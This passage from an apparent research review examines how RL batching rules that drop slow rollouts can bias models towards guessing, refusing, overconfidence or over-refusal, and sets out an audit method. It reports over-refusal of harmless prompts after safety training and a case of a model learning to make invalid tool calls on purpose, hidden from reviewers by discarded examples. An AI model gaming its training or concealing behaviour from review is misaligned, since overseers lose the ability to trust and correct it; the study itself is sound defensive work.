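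The effect of length also depends on how hard the question is. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared each response's length with the typical length of correct answers to the same question, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On questions that a model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below that length and fell for shorter and longer responses. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. Length thus matters most on the questions whose groups of responses most often contain both right and wrong answers, and these questions supply most of the training signal.

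In the same study, rewarding brevity directly shortened the 4-billion-parameter model's answers at first, but they later grew again, mostly because wrong answers got longer. Rewarding length made answers longer, but their later growth coincided with more repetition.

Nohara and colleagues varied the strength of explicit length penalties across three models. On AIME 2024, the best version of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7 per cent with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5 per cent with over 12,000. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising as answers got longer, from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent. Shortening answers can therefore help on most problems but reduce accuracy on the hardest.

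Their data also come closest to measuring variety. As responses got longer, the model's most common answer to a problem was correct more often, but individual attempts differed from it more. The best training responses would therefore be longer for someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one than for someone who takes a single answer. But this measures the spread of final answers, not the number of methods used to reach them. None of the four experiments that tilted batches reports how many methods the model still used, although losing slow methods is the main risk predicted by the arithmetic.

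Favoring hard prompts has a drawback too. In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026), training a model only on prompts it had initially solved in at most half of its attempts lengthened its answers to easy questions more than any other training set-up tested. Once the model has mastered easy prompts, they provide no training signal to curb the habits it learns on hard ones.

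### Correct answers from inconclusive reasoning

Accuracy can't show whether a short correct answer came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, a study from NVIDIA, measured this in four steps:

1. They collected responses to DAPO's mathematics problems from two reasoning models with 30 billion parameters.
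2. They cut off each response's reasoning after 90 per cent of its length.
3. The model finished the reasoning again, several times, from that point.
4. They recorded how often the new endings were correct, separately for three levels of difficulty and for different response lengths.

If the reasoning had determined the answer, nearly all of the new endings should have been correct. For short correct responses to hard problems, on average as few as 74 per cent were. At every level of difficulty, the new endings disagreed with the original result more often when the response was short. The study concludes that many short correct answers are partly due to luck, and that rewarding them reinforces poor reasoning.

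Separating the problems by difficulty strengthens the result, but the 90 per cent cut may exaggerate the difference between short and long responses. A long response may reach its answer early and spend the rest of its length checking, so the new endings can simply repeat an answer already in the text. A short response may be cut off just before it reaches its answer, even if its reasoning is sound. Recording where the answer first appeared would help show how much of the difference comes from the cut.

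Lucky successes don't by themselves make ordinary training favour guessing, because the penalties for unlucky failures offset them. In the guess-or-check example, the group average is 0.6. Of 100 guesses, 40 are right and get +0.4 each, while 60 are wrong and get −0.6 each, for a total of −20. Individual rewards are noisy, but they average −0.2, the true value of a guess, so training still discourages guessing.

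A bonus for answers that are both short and correct weakens the push against guessing. If every correct guess earns an extra half point, guesses earn 0.6 on average and checked answers 0.8, so the push is half as strong. If the bonus is more than one point, guesses earn more on average than checked answers, and training favors guessing. Keeping only fast responses instead leaves both lucky and unlucky guesses in the batch but removes the careful answers that would have outscored them, so guesses are compared mainly with one another.

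Qian and colleagues turned their measurement into a training method by replacing each response's reward with the average score of eight new endings. When a response has a wrong answer but still earns a positive advantage, the method also swaps in one of the correct endings. Across three years of AIME problems, average accuracy was 3.0 points higher than with GRPO for one model and 1.1 for the other. The method roughly doubles the compute needed for generation. Qian and colleagues report no repeated runs and chose each method's best checkpoint using the same tests on which they report results, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They also give no results by difficulty after training.

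The team then added a bonus for brevity, but only for responses that had earned a positive advantage under the new reward. No checkpoint averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, even with a bonus of three points for a response one standard deviation shorter than average. GRPO with an ordinary length penalty got below 15,000 tokens, but with lower accuracy. Some of the brevity from ordinary length penalties may therefore come from answers the model cannot reliably repeat.

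## What is known about refusal, abstention and honesty

Mathematics scores are a poor guide to whether a model refuses harmful requests or abstains when it can't answer a question. To test how batch composition affects these behaviours, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same prompts, including harmful requests and unanswerable questions. One run would wait for every rollout, and the other would keep only the first rollouts to finish. The published tests of RollPacker, APRIL and DARTS make roughly this comparison, but they report reward, accuracy and response length, not refusal or abstention.

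The evidence on refusal and abstention is indirect because the studies changed something other than the treatment of slow rollouts. The closest to a direct test compared GRPO with DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, on a safety task. Other studies of safety training describe groups of rollouts that give no training signal, but don't vary how the system handles them. The largest effects come from the least direct evidence, where the training data contained no unanswerable questions.

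### Requests that a model always or never refuses

Safety training tends to produce groups of rollouts that all refuse or all comply. A model that has already had some safety training may refuse a plainly harmful request in all eight rollouts, but comply in all eight if someone disguises the request as a scene from a novel. When a refusal earns 1 and compliance earns 0, every advantage in both groups is zero.

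Discarding these groups does not change the direction of the reward's update, as the neutrality proof shows, but it does remove any KL penalty on requests that the model reliably refuses.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained a safety classifier, a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Any rollout with the wrong label or format earned zero reward, so in many groups every rollout scored zero. When the team tried DAPO, its filter repeatedly rejected entire batches. The system kept generating replacements until it reached its generation limit, and training ended early.

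GRPO continued training on the same task because it doesn't require a full batch of mixed groups. Suppose a batch needs 128 groups, 2 per cent of groups are mixed, and the system can generate at most ten batches' worth of groups before an update. Those ten batches contain about 26 mixed groups, so DAPO never fills its batch of 128. GRPO makes a small update from the two or three mixed groups in each batch.

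DAPO's best average F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, was 0.824 across five test sets, compared with 0.836 for GRPO. The shorter training could explain such a small gap, and DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways besides the filter. Recognising a harmful prompt is also a different skill from refusing it. The experiment is good evidence that dynamic sampling can stall on a safety task, but weak evidence that it makes a model less safe.

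### Learning to refuse disguised requests

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 800 plain harmful requests that it already refused and about 800 disguised versions, written by an attacking model, that it had complied with. Compliance scored 0, and a refusal scored between 0.55 and 1 depending on its quality. The team reports that rollouts for the same prompt mostly agreed and therefore gave almost no gradient. Even so, GRPO raised the refusal rate on the disguised requests from 0 to 48 per cent.

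A model with a measured refusal rate of zero may still refuse occasionally. If it refuses a disguised request once in a hundred attempts, 8 per cent of groups of eight are mixed. If it refuses once in ten attempts, 57 per cent are mixed, so learning speeds up as refusals become more common.

The team's account of the missing gradient is also only partly right. Eight rollouts that all comply do produce no gradient, because they all score zero. But eight refusals of differing quality get different scores, and GRPO magnifies small differences by dividing by the standard deviation. If four refusals score 0.8 and four score 0.9, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four rollouts had complied and four had refused equally well. Such a group produces plenty of gradient, but it trains the model on how to word a refusal rather than when to refuse.

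Markasserithodi and colleagues left harmless requests out of the GRPO stage, reasoning that the model already handled them well and would learn almost nothing from them. But if training made the model start refusing some harmless requests, the groups of responses sampled for those requests would contain both refusals and answers, and the reward would favor the answers. This correction can't happen when the training set contains no harmless requests.

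The finished model answered only 44 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, which are harmless but resemble dangerous requests, although it refused none of 100 ordinary requests. The omission may have contributed, but a later stage of supervised training included harmless requests. The team attributes the refusals to the disguised requests, which often used fiction or role play.

There is some evidence for this kind of spillover. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that different prompts produce during supervised safety training. Updates from harmful requests closely resembled one another, and they were more similar to the update for refusing a harmless request that looks harmful than to the update for helping with it.

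### A safety run that needed more prompts

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) blame unanimous groups for GRPO's failure to make a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer. They saw no learning with 30 training prompts. They had added a safety instruction to every prompt, which made it more likely that all eight responses in a group would be refusals. Each step used eight prompts, so each of the 30 came up about 80 times in 300 steps, and a prompt contributed nothing more to training once the model refused it every time.

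The team then used 1,000 prompts. The average reward on a validation set, which also included the safety instruction, rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150 and later fell. In the main test, without the instruction, 15.2 per cent of the model's responses were unsafe, compared with 15.4 per cent before training. The model learned something from GRPO training on the larger set, but it was not detectably safer in ordinary use.

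| Training prompts | 30 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses after GRPO | 21.3% | 23.7% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 16.6% | 15.2% |

If the team measured all of these rates the same way as the starting rate, small training sets made the model worse, and larger ones did too, but by less. A lack of signal alone can't explain that, because a model that receives no update doesn't change. Latif and colleagues suggest that the few prompts still producing mixed groups came to dominate the updates, which could explain it. But they didn't report the share of groups with zero advantages, and the exploratory runs may have differed in other settings.

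Evolution strategies, a second method, offer a partial check because they don't depend on differences between rollouts for the same prompt. They make slightly altered copies of the whole model and move towards those that score best. With 30 prompts, this method cut the unsafe rate to 9.9 per cent when an extra term held the weights near their starting values. Without that term, the rate was 13.8 per cent, a reduction that could be due to chance. Removing the need for mixed groups was evidently not enough to produce a clear reduction. The comparison with GRPO is also uneven, since evolution strategies used 90,000 training responses and GRPO used 19,200.

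### Safety after reasoning training

Reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't always weaken refusal. Latif and colleagues tested the published stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The "Think" version, unlike the "Instruct" version, reasons at length before answering. The table shows the share of final answers that were unsafe.

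| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Training on preferred responses | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Reinforcement learning made the Think version's answers safer on both collections. In the Instruct version, the changes were about the size of the difference between two tests of the same model, which was 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench. Most of the deterioration came earlier, during training on preferred responses.

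The effect of reinforcement learning on refusal seems to depend heavily on what the reward covers. Olmo 3's developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had an unsafe rate of 39 per cent on SORRY-Bench. The rate fell to 10 per cent in the version trained to follow instructions and to 35 per cent in the one trained on mathematics, but rose to 56 per cent in the one trained on general tasks. These comparisons show that refusal can survive reinforcement learning, but they can't show which batching rules are safe, because the stages differ in both data and objectives.

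Unfinished responses complicate any such measurement. In one of the study's tests, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model reached a final answer on 64 per cent of the AILuminate prompts, and 18.3 per cent of those answers were unsafe. Counting the unfinished responses as safe would lower the rate to 11.7 per cent, but most of them were long, repetitive and unrelated to refusal. Deleting overlong rollouts from training can make a model exceed the length limit more often, so it could also make the model look safer if unfinished responses are counted as safe.

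### Questions without an answer

The effect of missing cases is clearest for abstention. If every training problem has an answer, saying "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess sometimes gets 1. Training then favours guessing, no matter how small the chance of being right.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models on competition mathematics, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. After training, all four models abstained less often on unanswerable word problems, and one model's abstention rate fell from 30 per cent to 8 per cent.

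The team then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for instance by deleting a necessary fact, and rewarded only abstention on those. The table shows how often each model abstained after training.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
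| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell by five points or less, though it fell by up to ten on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The factual results are harder to interpret because every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that had learned to abstain on all factual questions would have scored 100 per cent on them.

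The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also mattered. For Qwen2.5-7B, a share of 1 per cent made little difference, while 10 per cent raised the average abstention rate to about 80 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 30 per cent. As a rough guide, a throughput rule would have to drop about nine in ten unanswerable groups to cause the same harm, which would cut a share of 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the experiment set the share through the composition of the dataset, not the speed of responses, and it gives no reason to think that a scheduler would drop unanswerable questions at anything like that rate.

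Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Abstain-R1*, using GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter model. About 30 per cent of their reinforcement learning questions were unanswerable.

| | With unanswerable questions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable questions | 68.1% | 4.4% |
| Abstains on answerable questions | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Correct on answerable questions | 57.2% | 67.5% |

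A developer who measured only accuracy on answerable questions would choose the second model. The first model scores lower on these questions mainly because it abstains when it should attempt an answer. When it answers one, it is right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 68 per cent for the second.

Rewarding abstention has no effect if the model never tries it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) scored a correct answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention somewhere in between. With an abstention reward of −0.25, abstaining is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 37.5 per cent. A 4-billion-parameter model already abstained on 7 per cent of multiple-choice medical questions. Training with an abstention reward of 0.3 raised that to 41 per cent and cut wrong answers from 27 to 10 per cent, but correct answers also fell,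 from 65 to 48 per cent.

On open-ended mathematics, a 2-billion-parameter model initially abstained on only 0.03 per cent of problems, and after reinforcement learning it never did. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, and the starting rate supports them, since only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. When they used supervised training to teach the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39 per cent of problems and answered 35 per cent correctly. With reinforcement learning alone, it answered 66 per cent correctly. They tested the trained models on only about 100 questions, so these percentages are approximate.

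### When missing rollouts change the reward

Honesty also involves how confident a model claims to be. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) trains a model to label each answer "sure" or "unsure". The system samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. It rewards "sure" when at least half of the ten agree with the answer, and "unsure" when fewer do. A separate reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

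The method did well on questions unlike those used in training. An and Xu tested models on general knowledge, scoring them both for answering when they knew the answer and for abstaining when they didn't. One model scored 70.8 out of 100 with the method, compared with 65.0 with a version of GRPO that used a single measure of uncertainty for each question. A second model scored 81.1, compared with 72.0.

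Their experiments compare ways of teaching abstention and don't test batching rules, but overcommitment could interfere with a reward like this one. Suppose four quick rollouts give the same wrong answer and six slow ones give the right answer. With all ten, the wrong answer has too little support, so the system rewards the model for being unsure of it. If the system keeps only the first eight, four matching rollouts are enough for an answer to count as agreed, so training rewards the model for being sure of the wrong answer. Late rollouts make the rewards themselves wrong here, whereas in the earlier guess-or-check example they distorted the update even though every reward in the batch was correct.

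### Do refusals and guesses finish first?

A flat refusal or a confident guess can take a few dozen tokens, while a response that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest may take many hundreds. If that difference is typical, a system that favours fast rollouts will over-represent refusals and guesses, and may train the model towards them. This early-finish hypothesis is plausible but untested.

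Overcommitment and dynamic sampling could make the problem hard to see. Suppose ten rollouts answer a borderline medical question. Eight are flat refusals that score 0.4, and two are careful partial answers that score 0.8. With all ten, the average is 0.48 and each careful answer has an advantage of +0.32 before any division by the standard deviation. If the refusals finish first and the system keeps only the first eight rollouts, the remaining scores are identical and the filter drops the group. The neutrality proof doesn't apply, because the full group had mixed scores until the system discarded the slow rollouts.

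A deadline could also teach a model to abstain too readily. If a model solves a problem 80 per cent of the time by working carefully, but only one in ten of its correct solutions finishes in time while all the wrong ones do, then only 29 per cent of the finished attempts are correct and their average reward is −0.43. With Jha and colleagues' abstention reward of −0.25, an immediate "I don't know" scores higher, so training favours giving up on a problem that the model can usually solve.

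The existing evidence on timing is mixed. In Liang and colleagues' run, the average response became shorter for most of training while abstention became more common, as one would expect if abstentions are short. But they don't report length separately for abstentions and answers, and accuracy on answerable questions also rose, so the answers may have become more concise.

An example from Shi and colleagues suggests that an honest abstention can be slower than a guess. The task is to find which number someone erased from a list of consecutive integers, but the problem omits a fact needed to solve it. The model with ordinary training assumes that the list has 18 numbers and answers quickly. The model trained on unanswerable problems works through the algebra, finds that infinitely many lists fit and only then says that it doesn't know. A deadline would favour the guess. The team chose this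 single example, but it fits Qian and colleagues' finding that short correct answers to hard problems are often partly due to luck.

Latif and colleagues provide two indirect clues about refusals. Both of their evolution-strategy runs shortened responses by about a quarter, but only one made the model clearly safer, so shorter responses don't necessarily mean more refusals. They also tested four sizes of Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the increase for the largest model could be chance. If, within a single mode, responses with more reasoning are also more likely to comply, keeping the fastest responses for training would push a model towards refusing requests, including harmless ones.

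## How to audit what the batch leaves out

Published experiments can't tell a developer whether its own batching rules favour guesses, refusals or easy prompts, because that depends on the model, the prompts and the hardware. A developer can find out by auditing a training run in five steps:

1. Log every rollout that starts, with the reason if it never reaches an update.
2. Compare inclusion rates across types of prompt.
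3. Finish and score a random sample of the abandoned rollouts.
4. Estimate the update with and without the missing rollouts.
5. Train matched models with the rule on and off, and compare how they behave.

### Logging rollouts from the start

The log should include an entry for each rollout as soon as it starts, because software that writes entries only on completion has no record of the rollouts it stopped. Each entry should give the prompt and its type, the model version or versions that generated the response, the response's length, its score if it has one, and when the trainer used it. If the rollout was excluded, the entry should also give the reason and whether its score still counted in the group average. In the guess-or-check example, whether the score counted could determine which behaviour training reinforced.

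Developers should assign each rollout's type from its prompt, because they can label a question as unanswerable or a request as harmful before the model writes anything. A label based on the response, such as "abstained", would be missing for many of the abandoned rollouts.

The text of the rollouts is worth storing too. Chakma and colleagues wanted to know whether hard prompts improve slowly because their rare correct answers contain poor reasoning, but they couldn't check because they hadn't stored the responses from training. Storage costs little compared with training. At four bytes per token, 100 million rollouts averaging 10,000 tokens take up about four terabytes.

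Some kinds of exclusion leave much more evidence than others:

| What happened | What the system already has | What an auditor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The filter dropped a group with identical scores | Full text and every score | Nothing |
| The system masked a finished rollout | Full text and usually a score | Check whether the score counted in the average |
| A finished rollout was too stale, or too short and early | Full text, perhaps no score | Score it |
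| Faster rollouts filled the batch, or the scheduler stopped a straggler | Part of the text | Finish it and score it |
| The system postponed a prompt and started again | Part of the first response and all of the second | Finish the first response and compare the two |
| The response reached the length limit | Text up to the limit | Continue it under a longer limit |
| The environment crashed | Text and error messages up to the crash | Find the cause, then rerun the task if the model wasn't responsible |

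### What open training frameworks record

Developers who use open training software already have part of this log. AReaL's *Diagnosing RL Performance*, a guide to the framework TAILROLL runs on, lists one reward metric for all rollouts and another for those the trainer used. The two metrics differ when dynamic sampling is on.

Averaging reward over only the mixed groups can hide progress. Suppose that early in training 10 per cent of groups are all correct, 40 per cent are all wrong and the mixed half averages 0.5. The average reward over all groups is 0.35. Later, 40 per cent are all correct and 10 per cent are all wrong, which raises the overall average to 0.65, while the mixed groups still average 0.5. Leaving out slow rollouts can instead inflate the logged reward, as in the TAILROLL calculation.

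Hecate0821 (2025), in *[trainer] feat*, a proposed change to verl, identifies the same problem with dynamic sampling and adds metrics from before and after the filter. An auditor also needs the scores themselves, because the proposed filter drops any group whose scores are all positive, even if they differ. In the safety training by Markasserithodi and colleagues, where every refusal scored at least 0.55, it would discard a group of eight refusals of varying quality even though their advantages weren't zero.

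verl's asynchronous trainer has a blind spot. The metrics in verl's *Recipe* include the number of stale samples used in training and the share of rollouts that more than one model version wrote. They describe what reached the trainer, so they can't show what the system left out.

slime, a framework built around the generation engine SGLang, records reasons. slime marks each sample as completed, truncated, aborted or failed, and a filter written to the specification in slime's *Customization Guide* can return a reason for the log along with its decision. When the system has enough data and aborts the remaining requests, it can also recover their unfinished text, according to LMSYS (2025), the organisation that announced slime. An auditor could therefore finish those responses later.

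Prime Intellect's prime-rl has the most detailed documentation. According to its *Training* page, the software reports each rollout metric for "all" rollouts and for "effective" ones, separately for each training environment. By default, it drops rollouts more than eight versions old. A newer edition of the page describes a warning that appears when the system discards more than half of the rollouts in a window, with counts of those that were stale, failed or carried no signal. The newer edition also describes a metric for the share of rollouts that timed out. The software excludes timed-out rollouts from training but scores them in evaluation, so training and evaluation rewards may not be comparable.

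prime-rl has two ways of removing groups without a signal, and an audit should count them separately. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms* explains that the default filter removes responses with zero advantage and doesn't replace them. An optional "gate" rejects groups whose advantages are all close to zero and requests new ones. The gate's default-style example uses a range from −0.05 to +0.05, so it can reject groups that still carry a weak signal. Rejected groups stay visible to the software that chooses prompts. But the default filter also removes its responses from the metric that tracks how far the model has moved from the version that generated the data, so that metric may miss changes on mastered prompts.

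These metrics mostly describe whole environments. If answerable and unanswerable questions share one environment, the average can hide a large difference between them. Giving each type its own environment would solve this without new software.

### Comparing inclusion rates

Suppose a run starts 10,000 prompts, of which 500 are unanswerable. The system keeps 300 of those and 8,550 of the other 9,500.

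| Type of prompt | Started | Kept | Inclusion rate | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 500 | 300 | 60% | 1.67 | 500 |
| All others | 9,500 | 8,550 | 90% | 1.11 | 9,500 |

The gap is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{9{,}500}} = 0.022$$

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Unanswerable prompts make up 5 per cent of the prompts started but 3.4 per cent of those kept.

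The margin calculation assumes that prompts arrive or go missing independently of each other. Counting rollouts as if they were prompts would understate the margin. If the 500 were rollouts from only 50 prompts, and all ten rollouts for a prompt always arrived or went missing together, the margin would be about 14 points.

A low inclusion rate isn't necessarily harmful. If 150 of the 200 missing unanswerable prompts had groups with identical scores, losing them didn't change the direction of the reward-driven update, and the other 50 should be investigated. The log should record the first reason for each exclusion. Otherwise, a group whose scores became identical only after its slow rollouts were dropped will look like it was filtered harmlessly.

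### Weighting the rollouts that remain

Inverse-probability weighting makes each kept prompt also represent missing prompts of the same type. The weight is one divided by the inclusion rate, which is 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 for unanswerable prompts and 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 for the others. Multiplying the number of kept prompts of each type by its weight restores the original totals of 500 and 9,500.

In training, the weight multiplies a prompt's contribution to the update. The pairwise formula from Nomand and colleagues implies that, if individual responses go missing from a group, the correct weight depends on the chance that both responses in a pair arrive. If two responses each arrive independently 60 per cent of the time, both arrive 36 per cent of the time, so their comparison needs a weight of 1/0.36, or about 2.78.

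Weighting works only if the missing cases resemble the kept ones of the same type. Suppose the model gives one response to each unanswerable prompt, abstaining on 250 and guessing on 250. All the guesses arrive in time, but only 50 of the abstentions do. The weight of 1.67 makes these count as 417 guesses and 83 abstentions. The total is right, but the abstention rate is 17 per cent instead of 50.

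Nor can weighting represent a type that the system never keeps, because there is nothing to multiply. If it keeps five of the 500, each has a weight of 100, and one odd response counts as a hundred. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$. In the worked table, the 8,850 kept prompts are worth 8,780 equally weighted ones, so the correction costs almost nothing. With only five unanswerable prompts left, the 8,555 kept prompts are worth about 1,650.

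Capping the weights limits the noise but brings back the bias. With a cap of 2, those five prompts would count as 10 instead of 500. According to Li's *Rollout Correction*, 2 is also verl's default cap on the probability ratio that corrects for staleness. Li lists filtered data among the problems this ratio can address, but the ratio doesn't depend on inclusion probabilities, so it can't replace the weights in the table.

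### Finishing what the system abandoned

A developer can find out how abandoned rollouts would have ended by resuming a random sample from their saved text and scoring the results. The model version that started each rollout should finish it, since a newer one might take a different approach. Resuming an agent task also requires the saved state of its environment. The system in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* can already suspend a rollout and store its full state to free the hardware for other jobs.

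In the example, 200 abstentions are missing. Suppose the developer finishes 50 of the 200 abandoned responses and finds that all 50 abstain. Each represents four abandoned responses, so the estimate is 200 missing abstentions. Adding the 50 that arrived in time gives 250, the true number. This method works even for a type of response that never reached the trainer, because every abandoned response had a known chance of follow-up.

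The developer can then calculate how the missing responses would have affected the update. Suppose an abstention earns 1 and a guess earns 0, and the system compares each response with the average for all unanswerable prompts:

| Responses used | Estimated abstentions out of 500 | Push towards abstaining, per prompt started |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 250 | +0.250 |
| The 300 kept | 50 | +0.083 |
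| The 300 kept, each with a weight of 1.67 | 83 | +0.139 |
| The 300 kept, plus 50 finished later with a weight of 4 | 250 | +0.250 |

For a fuller comparison, the developer can compute the whole update both ways on one saved version of the model and measure the angle between the two updates. Random variation alone will produce some difference, so the developer should also compare updates from two random halves of the complete data.

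Both estimates should use the same number of responses. Chakma and colleagues examined an earlier claim that updates from easy prompts resemble one another much more than updates from hard prompts do. The hard prompts had a median of 8 correct responses for estimating each update, while the easy ones had 65. Updates from easy prompts initially looked 2.3 times as similar, but the ratio fell to 1.5 when every prompt supplied 11 correct responses. This second comparison also dropped the hardest prompts, which had too few correct responses, so it doesn't give the true ratio for the full set.

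Finishing a sample of the abandoned rollouts is enough. For a proportion near one half, 100 finished rollouts give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 400 give about 5. A run that starts a million rollouts and abandons 200,000 could finish 1,000 of the abandoned ones. Even if each used five times as many tokens as the average rollout, this would add only half a per cent to the tokens generated. The audit can also run when hardware is idle, since no update depends on it.

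The developer has to decide how much longer to let responses run when they hit the length limit, and the limit used in deployment is a sensible choice. A longer limit won't always change the conclusion. When Chakma and colleagues raised the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens in an evaluation, the share of responses cut off fell from 9.6 to 3.2 per cent, but the set of prompts classed as hard changed no more than it did when they repeated the test without changing the limit.

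### Training with the rule on and off

An estimate of one update can't show how a bias builds up as the model generates its own later data. To measure that, a developer has to train matched models that start from the same weights and use the same prompts, reward and number of useful groups per update. A third set of runs should drop the same number of rollouts at random, to separate the effect of which rollouts are missing from the effect of having less data. Chakma and colleagues used this kind of control in their experiments on removing prompts.

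Changing only the rule can be difficult. AReaL's guide suggests switching to synchronous training to check whether asynchronous training is causing a problem, but its recommended configuration changes three settings, including the update formula. A difference between the synchronous and asynchronous runs could come from any of the three.

Gholipour and colleagues provide a better example for the engineering side. Their baseline and modified runs use the same software, with a separate switch for each mechanism, and every job records its configuration and code version. Before training, they send an identical request to every engine and generally treat a run as comparable if the fastest engine is no more than 1.3 times as fast as the slowest. This check matters for a speed-based rule because an unusually slow machine changes which rollouts the rule excludes.

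One run with the rule and one without are not enough to measure its effect. In verl's account of its asynchronous trainer, three synchronous runs with the same listed training settings, but on 32, 64 and 128 GPUs, had final scores of 24.5, 23.3 and 29.6 per cent on AIME 2024, a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If that is typical, five runs with the rule and five without would measure the difference with a margin of error of about 5 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take more than 20 runs of each kind. A larger test set can reduce evaluation noise, but not the variation between training runs.

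The developer should fix the tests before training, and score them at several points during the run as well as at the end:

- **Refusal:** harmful requests, both plain and disguised, together with harmless requests that look dangerous.
- **Abstention:** unanswerable questions, together with answerable ones to detect a model that gives up too readily.
- **Calibration:** whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it claims 90 per cent confidence in 200 answers and gets 150 right, it is overconfident by 15 points.
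- **Hard problems:** problems that the starting model rarely solved, with the results reported separately from the overall average.

Classifying a problem as hard takes many attempts, which should be pooled. With 128 attempts per problem, Chakma and colleagues got more repeatable sets of hard problems by using one pooled solve rate than by requiring a problem to count as hard in each of four batches of 32. Repeated sets overlapped by 88 per cent with pooling and 79 per cent without. Tests should also include previously mastered prompts, because Qin and colleagues found that performance on some of them declines. Every test should count unfinished responses separately, so that a model doesn't appear safer or more cautious merely because it failed to answer.

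Matched training takes by far the most compute of any part of the audit because it requires 15 runs: five with the rule, five without it and five with random removal. Few developers would do this with their largest model, but they could use a smaller one and check that its inclusion rates by prompt type resemble those of the main run.

### What developers disclose

Readers can't judge the effect of the rules from a description alone. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes its measures against length bias and staleness, but the description doesn't include how many rollouts or tokens each one removes, or from which datasets, so outside readers can't compare inclusion rates.

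Gholipour and colleagues disclose more about TAILROLL. On two workloads that replay recorded response lengths, the system stopped 0.06 and 0.02 rollouts per step and masked 167 and 49 tokens per step. Dividing masked tokens by stopped rollouts suggests that each stopped rollout had already produced roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, while the median responses had only 101 and 77. These two counts can show how unusually long the excluded rollouts were, but not whether they would have been correct. The team also acknowledges that its reward comparisons don't prove that stopping these rollouts leaves learning unaffected.

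Some developers also review transcripts from training. When DeepSeek builds coding tasks, a separate AI agent reads several attempts to look for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also rechecks the quality of its tasks using rollouts from each new run. The report doesn't specify whether these rechecks include rollouts that the trainer discarded.

The choice of transcripts can determine what a review finds. Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls while Composer was learning to make such calls on purpose. Reviewers who read only the examples used for training would have found none of these calls, however many examples they read. A technical report or system card (a safety report published with a model) that describes a transcript review should therefore state how many rollouts were started, how many were excluded for each reason, and which group the reviewers sampled from.

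Software can make these reviews easier to check. Prime Intellect's local dashboard lets an AI agent write a report on a run, quoting from the transcripts. The dashboard then compares each quotation with the stored file and marks it as verified or broken. This catches invented quotations, but a report can still mislead if it draws on an unrepresentative sample.

### Privacy and outside review

Complete logs can contain sensitive material. DeepSeek builds some of its training tasks from coding sessions and workflows that employees and outside partners provide, and Cursor trains on interactions with real users. Rollouts from such tasks may include private code, passwords or personal details, and rollouts on harmful requests may include dangerous instructions. A developer can limit access to the text and delete it after a fixed period, keeping only the labels, lengths, scores and reasons for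 exclusion, but has to finish the follow-up sample before the text is deleted.

How much an outside reviewer can do depends on access:

- **With only the finished model,** a reviewer can test refusal, abstention and calibration, but can't attribute a weakness to the batching rules.
- **With a table of counts by prompt type and reason,** a reviewer can compare inclusion rates without seeing any private text. Very small counts may still need merging, since they could identify a customer or project.
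- **With supervised access to the logs and saved models,** a reviewer can choose which abandoned rollouts to finish, check the scores and estimate the missing part of the update.
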